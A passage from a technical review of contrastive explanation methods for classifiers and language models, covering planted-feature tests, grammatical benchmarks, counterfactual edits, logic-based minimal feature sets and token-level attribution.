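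Visser and colleagues extract concepts only from images of the target class, so "why a beagle rather than a foxhound?" uses beagle concepts, and the reverse question uses foxhound concepts. Swapping the classes should only reverse the signs of the scores, but here it also changes the list of concepts. A feature that foxhounds have and beagles lack may never appear in the beagle explanation, even if its absence contributed to the network's decision. Visser and colleagues propose using one set of concepts for all classes, perhaps extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent each activation with a few concepts from a large shared list.

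## Tests where the distinguishing feature is known in advance

Removing a highlighted wing or erasing a concept can show that it affected the margin, but not whether the explanation missed a more important feature. To check that, an experimenter needs to know the distinguishing feature in advance.

When the distinguishing feature is not known in advance, it is hard to tell whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it identifies what the model relied on, or only *plausible*, meaning that it matches the reason a person would give. If an explanation of "surgeon rather than dentist" highlights the word "transplant", most readers will accept it, even if the model relied on the name of the hospital. If it highlights the hospital's name, they can't tell whether the explanation method failed or the model did rely on that name.

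One way to know the distinguishing feature in advance is to plant it in the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, describes a test for text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues. They add a shortcut word to the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether each explanation method ranks it near the top. According to the review, human annotations can't provide this check because they don't show what the model relied on. A test of a contrastive method also needs a planted word that separates some pairs of classes but not others.

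### Planting a word that marks one label

Jacovi and colleagues ran such a test on natural language inference. They trained three versions of RoBERTa on MultiNLI, adding a word to the start of every hypothesis. In each version, the word marked one label and was the same for the other two:

| Marked label | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "Indeed," | "Though," | "Though," |
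| Contradiction | "Indeed," | "No," | "Indeed," |
| Neutral | "And," | "And," | "Though," |

The added word was masked in 10% of the training examples so that masked inputs would not be new to the models. All three models were more than 97% accurate, compared with 90.1% for the model trained on the original sentences, which indicates that the three models used the added word.

The researchers then masked each word of a hypothesis and ranked the words by how much the pairwise probability fell. If entailment is the marked label and is either the fact or the foil, the added word should come first. If the fact and foil are contradiction and neutral, some other word should come first, because "Though," appears with both. On samples of 1,000 sentence pairs, the method gave the expected result 98.45% of the time when entailment was marked, 96.9% for contradiction and 96.1% for neutral.

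The test shows whether a method is contrastive only when the marked label is neither the fact nor the foil. "Though," rules out entailment, so it is strong evidence for both contradiction and neutral. A method that explained only the contradiction logit could rank "Though," first for every foil. It would then pass when the foil was entailment and fail when it was neutral.

Each prediction has two possible foils, and the three labels are about equally common, so this case should make up about a third of the checks. A method that always chose the added word would score about 67%. Even if all the errors occurred in this third, Jacovi and colleagues' method would have passed about 95%, 91% and 88% of those checks.

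But in this case any word except the added one counts as correct. The test shows that the method avoids shared evidence, but doesn't show that it finds the word that separates contradiction from neutral. Running an ordinary attribution method on the same sentences would have shown how much the contrast helped.

In a second check, they masked the added word and compared the foils. When the word marked entailment and the model predicted neutral, the pairwise probability fell by 0.101 against entailment and by 0.002 against contradiction. Masking affected the marked label more than the other foil in all six combinations of marked label and prediction, although in the closest case the effects were 0.017 and 0.006. These effects are small for a word that gives the label away, probably because the rest of the sentence is usually enough to identify the label.

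A single word in a fixed position is about the easiest feature to find. A method that misses it is unlikely to work on real text, but one that finds it may still fail on something like gender, which many words in a biography can reveal.

### Images with one informative half

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built BlockMNIST, an image dataset in which the distinguishing feature is known. Each image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

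Networks trained on these images were 99.99% accurate, and blacking out the patterned block changed almost none of their predictions, so a faithful explanation should highlight only the digit. But the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. The gradients highlighted only the digit in networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the input.

Shah and colleagues suspected *feature leakage*, meaning that the gradient for one image also shows where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they trained new networks on images where the digit was always at the top. These networks' gradients highlighted the digit and not the pattern.

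They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. The input is a row of blocks, and the signal that determines the class appears in one block chosen at random from the first half. They showed that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can have the largest possible margin and a gradient that is equally large in every block of the first half and zero in the second. Such a gradient shows which blocks could contain the signal, but not which one does in a given input.

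The theorem also applies to a contrastive gradient, so naming a foil doesn't solve this problem. The theorem is about the gradient of the loss, which with two classes is the margin's gradient multiplied by a single number.

The gradient is right in one sense, since adding part of a digit to the patterned block might well change the margin. But it describes the effect of possible changes to the image, and the person asking probably wants to know which part of the existing image decided the class.

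Multiplying each gradient by its input helps in the simplest version of this setting, where the input is ten numbers and all but one are zero, because the product is zero everywhere except at the signal. It is less certain to help with BlockMNIST, because the lines in the patterned block aren't zero.

For ordinary photographs, where nobody knows the right answer, Shah and colleagues used a retraining test called DiffROAR:

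1. Train a network and rank each image's pixels by the size of their gradients.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top-ranked pixels, such as the top 10%, and another that keeps the same number of bottom-ranked pixels.
3. Train a new network on each copy and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

If large gradients identify useful pixels, the difference should be positive, and for a random ranking it should average zero. For standard residual networks on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever the copies kept less than 40% of the pixels. The pixels with the smallest gradients were therefore more useful for classification than those with the largest. For a simpler type of network, the difference was positive on photographs of house numbers, but on pictures of clothing it was about the same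 as for random rankings. It was consistently positive for the networks trained to resist small changes.

The results were similar for gradients of the loss, so the arbitrary constant that can be added to every logit doesn't explain them. Retraining avoids testing a network on partly blank images it was never trained on. But it measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. The shape of the blank area might also reveal the class. The BlockMNIST results are easier to interpret because blacking out the pattern showed directly that the original network hardly needed it.

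### Grammatical rules as the known answer

Language models can be tested without planting a feature, because grammar often determines which earlier word the choice between two forms should depend on. In "Craig explored that grocery store", the word "that" requires "store" rather than "stores". *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) used such sentences to compare ordinary and contrastive explanations.

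They adapted three existing methods. Write q_t for the model's output for the token it chose, called the target, and q_f for its output for the foil. Each input token i has a vector x_i, and the contrastive gradient is g_i = ∇(q_t − q_f), taken with respect to x_i. The three scores for token i are:

- Contrastive gradient norm: the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in g_i.
- Contrastive gradient times input: the dot product g_i · x_i.
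- Contrastive erasure: q_t − q_f with the full input, minus q_t − q_f after replacing x_i with zeros.

If the outputs are logits, all three explain the margin. In one example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary explanations usually give the highest score to the last word, "from", which rules out verbs without "-ing". In contrastive explanations, "dog" supports "barking" over "crying", and "stop" supports "barking" over "walking".

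The sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical English sentences, one grammatical and one not. Yin and Neubig say they chose 12 patterns, but their results list 11. They wrote rules to find the deciding word, the one that determines which sentence is grammatical, and scored each explanation in three ways. The *dot product* adds up the scores of the deciding words. *Probes needed* measures how far down the first deciding word is when words are ranked by score. *Mean reciprocal rank* averages 1 divided by that word's rank, so ranks of 1, 2 and 4 in three sentences would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58.

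Contrastive explanations agreed better with the grammatical rules overall, but the gains in mean reciprocal rank were often small. The table shows mean reciprocal rank averaged over the 11 listed patterns for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion).

| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
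| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Random scores gave 0.57 for both models, because the sentences are short and a guess is often right. The ordinary methods were hardly better than guessing, and for GPT-Neo, contrastive gradient times input was hardly better either.

For most methods, the gain was larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction. This is partly because ordinary methods have an unfair advantage when the deciding word is adjacent. On GPT-2, ordinary gradient times input scored 0.984 for phrases such as "this mouse", where the deciding word comes just before the noun. With an adjective in between, as in "this upset child", it scored 0.345, which is worse than random. It was probably crediting the last word whether or not that word decided the prediction. The adjective made much less difference to the contrastive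 version, which scored 0.507 without it and 0.448 with it.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with newer methods that divide the logit difference among the input words. Across several models, these methods agreed with the grammatical rules better than gradients or erasure did. Ferrando and colleagues dropped the dot product because it favours the gradient norm, which is never negative.

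They also dropped two patterns because many of the sentences contained two clues. In "Many people have hidden away", both "Many" and "people" show that the verb should be plural, but the rule counts only "people" as correct. If the model relied on "Many", a faithful explanation would get a lower score.

This problem isn't limited to those two patterns. Grammar determines which word should decide the form, but the model may have used another word or a common phrase. Agreement with the rule is therefore evidence that an explanation is plausible, but it is evidence of faithfulness only if the model follows the rule. In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024) combined a BLiMP test with removal tests and concluded that their method was both more faithful and more plausible than others. The removal tests bear on faithfulness, while the BLiMP test directly supports only the claim about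 plausibility.

Ferrando and colleagues provide some evidence that the models use the deciding words. When those words contributed little to the logit difference, GPT-2 was much more likely to prefer the ungrammatical form. A more direct check would be to change "this" to "these" and see whether the model switches from "mouse" to "mice". If explanations were tested only on sentences where it switches, the text would still be natural, and the experimenter would have confirmed that the deciding word affects the model's choice.

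Researchers now use both designs to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses BLiMP pairs to define a loss from the margin between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but tests its attributions by the effects of removal. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) trains language models on invented facts, so only the documents containing a fact can have taught it. Attributions based on the usual loss almost vanished for words that the model predicted confidently. Using the log-odds instead made the important words stand out, which supports the earlier argument about saturation in a setting where the right answer is known.

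### Grouping foils by the evidence against them

Yin and Neubig also used their explanations to study what GPT-2 relies on when nobody has specified the answer. They expected it to use similar evidence to rule out grammatically similar foils. For each target word, they took 500 sentences from Wikipedia articles and computed an explanation against each of 10,000 foils. They then joined each foil's 500 explanations into one long vector and grouped foils with similar vectors.

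When the target was "he", one group consisted of feminine pronouns such as "she", "her" and "herself". When it was "page", one group consisted mostly of plural nouns such as "tabs", "icons" and "doors". Similarity between the model's word vectors doesn't fully explain these groups, because the nearest neighbours of "she" included "he" and "they", and those of "tabs" included both singular and plural nouns.

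Other groups are harder to interpret. For "back" and "five", the printed examples are mainly very common words such as "the", "to" and "in". When the target was "man", a group described as inanimate nouns included "mouse" and "fish". The examples suggest that the explanations contain grammatical information, but counting how many groups matched a grammatical category would provide stronger evidence.

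The explanations also suggested reasons for some mistakes. When GPT-2 chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, a gender-neutral name or a word of the opposite gender had often influenced it. Changing the name and rerunning the model would test this.

### Choosing between two words in speech translation

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, extended contrastive explanations to speech-to-text models. They studied translation from English into languages that mark gender. For example, an Italian translation of "I am curious" must use "curiosa" for a woman or "curioso" for a man. The English words don't determine which form to use, but the speaker's voice may influence the choice.

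The method divides a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, into small regions. It masks random combinations of these regions 20,000 times and measures how the probabilities of the two words change. A region's score is the average change over the runs in which it was masked.

They compared two ways of measuring that change. The *difference score*, which they took from Yin and Neubig, subtracts the fall in the foil's probability from the fall in the target's. The *relative score*, which Jacovi and colleagues used, is the fall in the pairwise probability. If the target has a probability of 0.9 and the foil 0.001, and masking a region halves both, the difference score is 0.4495, almost the 0.45 that an ordinary explanation would give. The relative score is zero, because masking the region leaves the ratio between the two words' probabilities unchanged.

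The same thing happened in real translations into French, where maps based on the difference score had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary maps, compared with 0.33 for maps based on the relative score. The relative drop used to test Finer-CAM has the same flaw. Subtracting logits instead of probabilities would avoid it.

Models usually build words from smaller pieces, which can also distort the comparison. The Italian "studente" (a male student) is the beginning of "studentessa" (a female student). In one sentence where the model had written the feminine word, multiplying the probabilities of the pieces gave the masculine word a higher probability (0.908) than the feminine (0.899). Allowing for the chance that the word would continue after "studente" reduced the masculine probability to 0.004.

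Nobody knew in advance which sounds decided the gender, so Conti and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting the highest-scoring regions. They measured *coverage* (how often the model still produced one of the two words) and *flip rate* (how often it switched to the foil in those cases). Coverage fell below 20% after they deleted 2% of the spectrogram using the difference score, but was still above 30% after they deleted 20% using the relative score. Deleting the top 5% by relative score switched more than 70% of the remaining feminine words to masculine, but the flip rate for masculine words levelled off at about 30%.

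The researchers suggest that the model uses masculine forms by default, so a masculine word may have no deciding feature in the audio. That would also make the high flip rate for feminine words less impressive, because deleting almost any information about the voice could make the model return to its default. Deleting random regions and comparing the flip rates would help settle this.

A follow-up, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025), supports the idea of a masculine default. With its representation of the audio replaced by zeros, the model gave the masculine form an average pairwise probability of 0.74 to 0.81, depending on the language.

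They also tested the common assumption that such models identify gender by pitch. The highest scores were instead in the range of the *formants*, resonant frequencies that distinguish vowels and also differ between men's and women's voices. In 36% to 46% of the examples where deletion changed the gender, depending on the language, the word with the highest score was "I". The model seems to have used the sound of the speaker's voice at that word.

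If the experimenters had treated pitch as the known answer, they might have marked a faithful explanation as wrong. But the deletion test doesn't rule pitch out, since 99.9% of the successful deletions included part of the pitch range. Changing a recording's pitch while keeping its formants the same, and then changing the formants while keeping the pitch the same, would show how much each contributes.

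## Finding the smallest change that switches the class

Conti and colleagues scored features first and then checked whether deleting them switched the output. Other methods search directly for the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier choose another class, and use the changed features as the explanation. The search confirms that the change switches the class, but it is harder to tell whether the changed features are what separates the two classes.

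### Features that must be present or absent

In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) developed a method of this kind for neural networks, using terms borrowed from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The three symptoms fit both illnesses, so the diagnosis depends on the missing ones.

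A *pertinent positive* is a minimal set of features in the input that is enough to produce the same classification. A *pertinent negative* is a minimal set of features missing from the input that would change the classification if added. For one handwritten 3, the pertinent positive was a group of pixels that still looked like a 3. The pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned the 3 into a 5. A test that only removes features can't find that line because it isn't in the image.

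To find a pertinent negative for an input x, the method searches for an addition δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

c · f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

- f(δ) rewards a switch. It is the original class's score minus its strongest rival's, both computed on x + δ, but it can't fall below −κ. The search therefore gains nothing more once the rival leads by κ.
- ‖δ‖₁ adds up the sizes of the changes and ‖δ‖₂² adds up their squares. Together they keep the addition small and limited to a few features.
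- AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar kinds of image best, so the last term penalises unnatural results.
- c, β and γ set the weight of each part.

For a pertinent positive, δ is instead a selection of the pixels already in the image, shown on a black background, and f rewards keeping the original class's score the highest.

In the digit experiment, f was the logit margin over the highest-scoring other class. The formula doesn't specify a foil, so the search moves toward whichever class is easiest to reach. In a second experiment, a network sorted a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk with 91.6% accuracy. For one medium-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was the vendor's absence from a list of forbidden parties. Adding the vendor to that list would have raised the rating to high. Dhurandhar and colleagues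 regard the choice of the closest class as a strength, but it doesn't explain why the invoice was rated medium rather than low.

Experts judged the explanations for 45 invoices. They accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, compared with 88.2% of the explanations from layer-wise relevance propagation and 86.6% of those from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. One invoice is 2.2% of the sample, so the pertinent positives' lead over relevance propagation is about one invoice. The judgements measure how plausible the explanations seemed to the experts rather than how faithfully they describe the classifier's behaviour.

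The third experiment used brain scans of 147 people with autism and 146 without. Dhurandhar and colleagues examined the explanations for ten of them. In four of the five people whom the classifier labelled as autistic, the pertinent positives mainly involved the brain's visual network, which agrees with earlier research on autism. Relevance propagation highlighted the visual network in only two of the five. However, the classifier was right for only 61% of people, so a faithful explanation of its decisions need not agree with that research.

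In all three experiments, every pertinent positive kept the original class and every pertinent negative changed it. But the search selects for these outcomes, so a perfect score shows only that the search succeeded.

### Choosing the foil before the search

*Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the *foil tree*, which starts from a named foil. The method collects examples, labels them with the classifier's outputs and trains a small decision tree to separate the foil from all other classes, giving more weight to examples similar to the input. The explanation is the set of tests that lead to the nearest foil leaf but not to the leaf containing the input. In Miller's arthropod example, a bee might end up in a "not fly" leaf because it has four wings, and the explanation would be that a fly has two.

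On three small datasets, with four kinds of classifier each, the explanations contained an average of 1.33 tests. The trees agreed well with the classifiers, averaging an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. But a tree can match a classifier's outputs while using different features, especially when two features tend to occur together. Each tree also learns to separate the foil from every other class, so some of its tests may rule out a third class rather than the fact. For the same reason, the answer to "why A rather than B?" may not be the reverse of the answer to "why B rather than A?"

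For text, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, trained a second language model to write the edits:

1. Mask the words with the largest gradient norms in many texts. Give the editor each masked text with its class label, and train it to fill the gaps.
2. To explain a decision, mask part of the text in the same way but give the editor the foil's label. Try different amounts of masking to find a small edit that makes the classifier choose the foil.

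They used the classifier's second most probable class as the foil.

| Task | Edits that reached the foil | Average size of edit, relative to text length |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (two classes) | 100% | 17.3% |
| Newsgroup posts (six topics) | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 91.5% | 33.1% |

When neither step used the label, the average edit to a film review grew from 17.3% to 36.9% of the text. Even with the label, an edit that changes a quarter of a newsgroup post leaves many changes that could account for the difference between two topics. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their search doesn't check whether part of an edit would have been enough to switch the class.

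The smallest edits were the most informative. In one film review, changing the rating from 7/10 to 4/10 switched the classifier to "negative", although the text was still overwhelmingly positive. In 902 edits that each changed at most 5% of a review, ratings were among the words that the editor removed or inserted most often relative to their frequency, which suggests that the classifier relied heavily on them.

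### Minimal sets and how they are related

Logic gives "smallest change" an exact meaning. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define two kinds of set for a given input:

- An *abductive explanation*, or sufficient set, is a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the class, whatever values the other features take.
- A *contrastive explanation*, or contrastive set, is a minimal set of features that allows a different class if those features are free to change while all the others stay fixed.

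"Minimal" means that no smaller set inside it would do. It doesn't mean that the set has the fewest features of any.

Suppose a classifier takes three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1. It outputs class 1 if x₁ is 1 and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is 1, and class 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1), it outputs class 1.

Keeping x₁ and x₂ at 1 guarantees class 1, so {1, 2} is a sufficient set, and so is {1, 3}. Keeping only x₂ and x₃ at 1 isn't enough, because x₁ could become 0. Freeing x₁ alone allows class 0, so {1} is a contrastive set. The other contrastive set is {2, 3}, because freeing both x₂ and x₃ allows class 0, but freeing only one of them doesn't.

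The sufficient sets and the contrastive sets determine each other through hitting sets. A *hitting set* of a family contains at least one member of every set in the family. The minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, {1} and {2, 3}, are the sufficient sets, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets are in turn the contrastive sets.

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that this holds in general, building on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faults. If a sufficient set shared no feature with some contrastive set, freeing the contrastive set could change the class while the sufficient set stayed fixed. That is impossible, because a sufficient set guarantees the class. Conversely, suppose a set includes a feature from every contrastive set but doesn't guarantee the class. Then freeing all the other features can change the class, so those features include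 a contrastive set that shares nothing with the first set, which contradicts the assumption.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature therefore belongs to some sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some contrastive set. A feature that can switch the class on its own, like x₁, belongs to every sufficient set. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding contrastive sets and then their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching for the smallest sufficient set directly, although finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard.

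Sufficiency here is a stricter requirement than being a pertinent positive, because a sufficient set has to keep the class for all possible values of the other features, while a pertinent positive has to keep it only when every other pixel is black.

### Fixing the foil with three or more classes

With more than two classes, the definition of a contrastive set allows a switch to any other class. Suppose the classifier above now outputs A where it used to output class 1, B whenever x₁ is 0, and C when x₁ is 1 but x₂ and x₃ are both 0. The contrastive sets for (1, 1, 1) are still {1} and {2, 3}, but changing x₁ gives B, while changing x₂ and x₃ gives C. Only x₁ explains why the class is A rather than B, and a list of both sets would obscure this.

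Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, remark that the definition is simple to adapt to a specific class. But the relationship that Ignatiev and colleagues proved between the two families no longer holds after this change, because guaranteeing class A means ruling out C as well as B. A similar relationship holds if sufficient sets only have to rule out the foil. In the example, keeping x₁ at 1 rules out B, and keeping either x₂ or x₃ at 1 rules out C. These are the minimal hitting sets of {1} and of {2, 3}, respectively.

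Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, include the foil in the question. Their answer has three parts: what favours the fact, what would have favoured the foil, and what the two cases share. Their example is a classifier that labels a bird "pelican" if it has a beak pouch, and "seagull" if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird whose label they explain is large, with a pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing.

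The smallest change that switches the class isn't always the difference between the shortest reasons for each class. To count as a seagull, this pelican would have to be small and have no pouch, but it could keep its white body and webbed feet. The shortest reason for pelican is a pouch, while the shortest reason for seagull is being small with a grey wing and no pouch. The grey wing is included because it is one feature where a white body and webbed feet are two, even though this bird wouldn't need a grey wing to be a seagull.

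The bird's size helps to rule out the foil, "seagull", but plays no part in the rule for pelicans, so an explanation of "pelican" alone would omit it.

Geibinger and colleagues also explained small decision trees trained on real data. One tree labelled an iris "versicolor" rather than "virginica". According to the program's output, the label depended on petal width, and with the same petal length but a width of more than 1.65 cm, the flower would have been labelled virginica. The researchers write in the paper that a longer petal would have changed the label, but by their own formulas that change alone would not have been enough. Even exact explanations are easy to misread, and they are also hard to compute. The researchers show that several versions of their problem are harder than NP-complete problems under standard assumptions.

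Much recent work still does not specify the foil. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, explain simple machines that read a string of characters and accept or reject it. They say their approach could handle more than two outcomes, but would treat all the alternatives alike. The concept-based search of Canizales and colleagues also accepts any other class as the foil.

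Canizales and colleagues also search for sufficient sets of concepts, such as "harbour" for a ship. Checking every combination of the remaining concepts would take too long, so they erase all of those concepts at once and see whether the prediction stays the same. This is valid if restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. They tested that assumption by restoring up to ten concepts, one at a time. The prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the model and the group of images, so some of their sufficient sets probably aren't sufficient. The contrastive sets don't depend on this assumption, because if erasing only part of a set changed the prediction, the set would not be minimal.

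### When several small changes work

An edit that switches the class from the fact to the foil must, as a whole, reverse the margin between them. If the edit is also minimal, every part of it is necessary given the rest. In a two-class problem, a minimal edit therefore can't include a change that moves both logits equally, because that would leave the margin as it was. With a third class, even a minimal edit may include such a change. Weakening the evidence that the fact and foil share can make the third class win, and an edit aimed at the foil may need extra changes to keep the third class's logit below the foil's.

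A minimal edit can also leave out features that separate the classes just as well. In the three-feature example, a search that stopped at {1} would not report x₂ or x₃. When Ignatiev and colleagues listed every contrastive set for ensembles of decision trees trained on six datasets, the average number per input ranged from 2 to 67.

Ross and colleagues found a similar variety in text. They selected 76 film reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the sentiment, where the rewrite also switched the classifier's prediction. Their own method switched the prediction on all 76 with edits of similar size, but it changed only about 30% of the words that the people had changed. Either edit was enough to switch the prediction, but on its own would have given a misleading picture of what the classifier relied on.

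One remedy, from Cuartas Granada and colleagues, is to score each feature by the share of sufficient sets that contain it. In the three-feature example, x₁ scores 1, and x₂ and x₃ score 0.5 each, which shows that x₁ is indispensable and that the other two can replace each other. But the scores require a complete list of the sufficient sets, which is often infeasible to compute for a large neural network.

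Another remedy is to look for explanations that recur across inputs. Canizales and colleagues found hundreds or thousands of concept sets for some groups of images, but in most groups ten or fewer were enough to give every image at least one explanation. Shorter sets tended to apply to more images. However, explanations that recur don't always make sense. One of the five most widely applicable sets for correctly labelled ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". The model may have used an odd feature, or the direction labelled "sausage" may represent something else, such as a long, rounded shape.

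### Unnatural inputs and adversarial changes

A search can also switch the class by producing an input unlike anything the classifier met in training. The formal definition of a contrastive set allows this, since one strange combination of values is enough to satisfy it. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) describes a stricter, probabilistic version, in which changing the features must switch the class with more than a chosen probability. Dhurandhar and colleagues use the autoencoder to avoid unfamiliar inputs, and Ross and colleagues use a language model to check that the edited text is about as predictable as the original.

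These safeguards can hide what the classifier uses. For one handwritten 2, a small part of the tail was enough to keep the classification. With the autoencoder, the explanation included a thicker tail and more of the curve, which made it look more like a 2, but the extra pixels weren't needed.

Even an odd-looking edit can correctly show what a classifier relies on. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. Changing a single pixel in a real 6, often near the edge of the image, switched the decision. The generator sometimes left grey pixels at the edges, which real digits rarely have, and the classifier had learned to use them to tell the two apart. Allowing only edits that produce natural-looking digits might have hidden this.

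*Adversarial examples* raise a more serious objection. These are inputs changed so slightly that people would still give them the same label, but the classifier gives a different one. Suppose an image consists of 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and the margin changes by 0.002 for each unit of change in any one of them. Shifting every number by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the margin reduces it by 150,000 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 3. Nobody would notice the shift, but it could easily reverse the classifier's decision. If the smallest change is often of this kind, we can't seem to use it to explain how two classes differ.

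Dhurandhar and colleagues say that their method adapts techniques for adversarial attacks but restricts the search. A pertinent negative can only add features, a pertinent positive can only keep existing ones, and both should involve few pixels. These restrictions rule out a faint change spread across the whole image, but not every adversarial change, because changing a single pixel can sometimes switch the class.

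Ross and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from contrastive edits by their purpose. An adversarial example is meant to make the classifier wrong while the true label stays the same, whereas a contrastive edit may or may not change the true label. Replacing a word with a synonym is a good attack, but it rarely shows a reader what separates two topics. The distinction is useful, but it can't settle individual cases. Their most revealing result came from changing a rating from 7/10 to 4/10 in a glowing review, but this arguably leaves the review positive, which would make the edit adversarial.

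An adversarial change meets the definition of a distinguishing feature because it alters the classifier's margin between the classes. But it has no meaning that a person could recognise, and often there is no sign that the same change matters in other inputs. Training a network to resist small changes may help with the first problem, since Shah and colleagues found that such networks' gradients highlighted the digit rather than the irrelevant pattern. The second problem requires testing the change on other inputs. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on ratings can change only the rating in many other reviews and measure the margin each time. Similarly, applying an edit's pixel changes to other images would show whether they have a consistent effect or only work in the image where the search found them.

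## Explaining why a language model chose one token over another

A language model generates text one *token* at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Choosing the next token is a classification problem whose classes are all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, usually tens of thousands or more. As in other classifiers, the last step computes one logit per class, so each token has its own logit.

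With so many classes, most of what raises one token's logit also raises the logits of many others. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". After "Le chien est", the grammar favours an adjective, which is evidence for "noir" but also for thousands of other words.

The evidence that matters depends on the foil, the token that the model's choice is compared with. Suppose a model is translating a sentence about a black dog into French and chooses "noir" after "chien". If the foil is "blanc" (white), the explanation should identify "black" in the English sentence. If the foil is "noire", the feminine form of "noir", it should identify "chien", which is masculine. If the foil is the English word "black", the instruction to translate into French matters most. An explanation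 of the logit of "noir" alone mixes all of this evidence together, along with the grammar.

A model that assigns each sentence pair one of three labels has only two possible foils for each prediction, so a researcher can report both. A language model has far too many foils to report them all, and a researcher can't tell from the text which one matters.

### Logits, log-probabilities and probabilities

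Even without a foil, the choice of output quantity makes a large difference to the explanation. Nguyen had the language model OLMoE-1B-7B answer 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each, then used integrated gradients to explain the answer tokens through their logits, log-probabilities and probabilities. Nguyen compared how the three versions ranked the prompt tokens using rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

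| Quantities compared | Rank correlation | Overlap among the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The first disagreement follows from the algebra of softmax, since the log-probability subtracts a weighted average of all the logits and the raw logit doesn't. The third is more surprising. At any single point, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, so the two should rank the tokens identically. But integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from an all-zero input to the real one. The probability version gives little weight to the parts of the path where the token was improbable, while the log-probability version counts them fully.

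Some of the disagreement may also be numerical error. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and this selection can switch abruptly along the path. Integrated gradients should give scores that add up to the total change in the output, but in a test on 60 of the questions, the median error was 56% of that change with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Deleting tokens in ranked order still beat random order for 91% of the explained tokens, so the rankings weren't just noise. It would be useful to know how well two runs on the same quantity agree when only the number of steps differs.

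Nguyen did not test a foil, but naming one would remove the first disagreement. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the margin, so any attribution method must give the same scores for both. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of the language model Llama 2, notes this equality in a footnote. The difference between the two probabilities is a different quantity and has the problems that Conti and colleagues found in speech translation.

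Besides choosing a foil, the analyst must decide which tokens can receive credit, because the model's input includes the tokens it has already written. In Nguyen's experiment, those tokens received 29% of the total attribution, compared with 25% for the question, 10% for the system prompt (the standing instructions before the question) and 36% for the markers that structure the conversation. Restricting credit to the prompt changed the ranking of the prompt tokens about as much as switching to a different output quantity did (a rank correlation of 0.63).

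Nguyen warns that the prompt can matter even when the model's own words get high scores. In the French example, "chien" correctly explains why the model wrote "noir" rather than "noire". But the model wrote "chien" because the English sentence mentions a dog, which an explanation of a single token doesn't show.

### Measuring the margin inside the network

Researchers who study how language models work internally had been using explicit foils for some time, though they usually call the margin the *logit difference*. They try to find a *circuit*, a small set of components that carries out a particular task.

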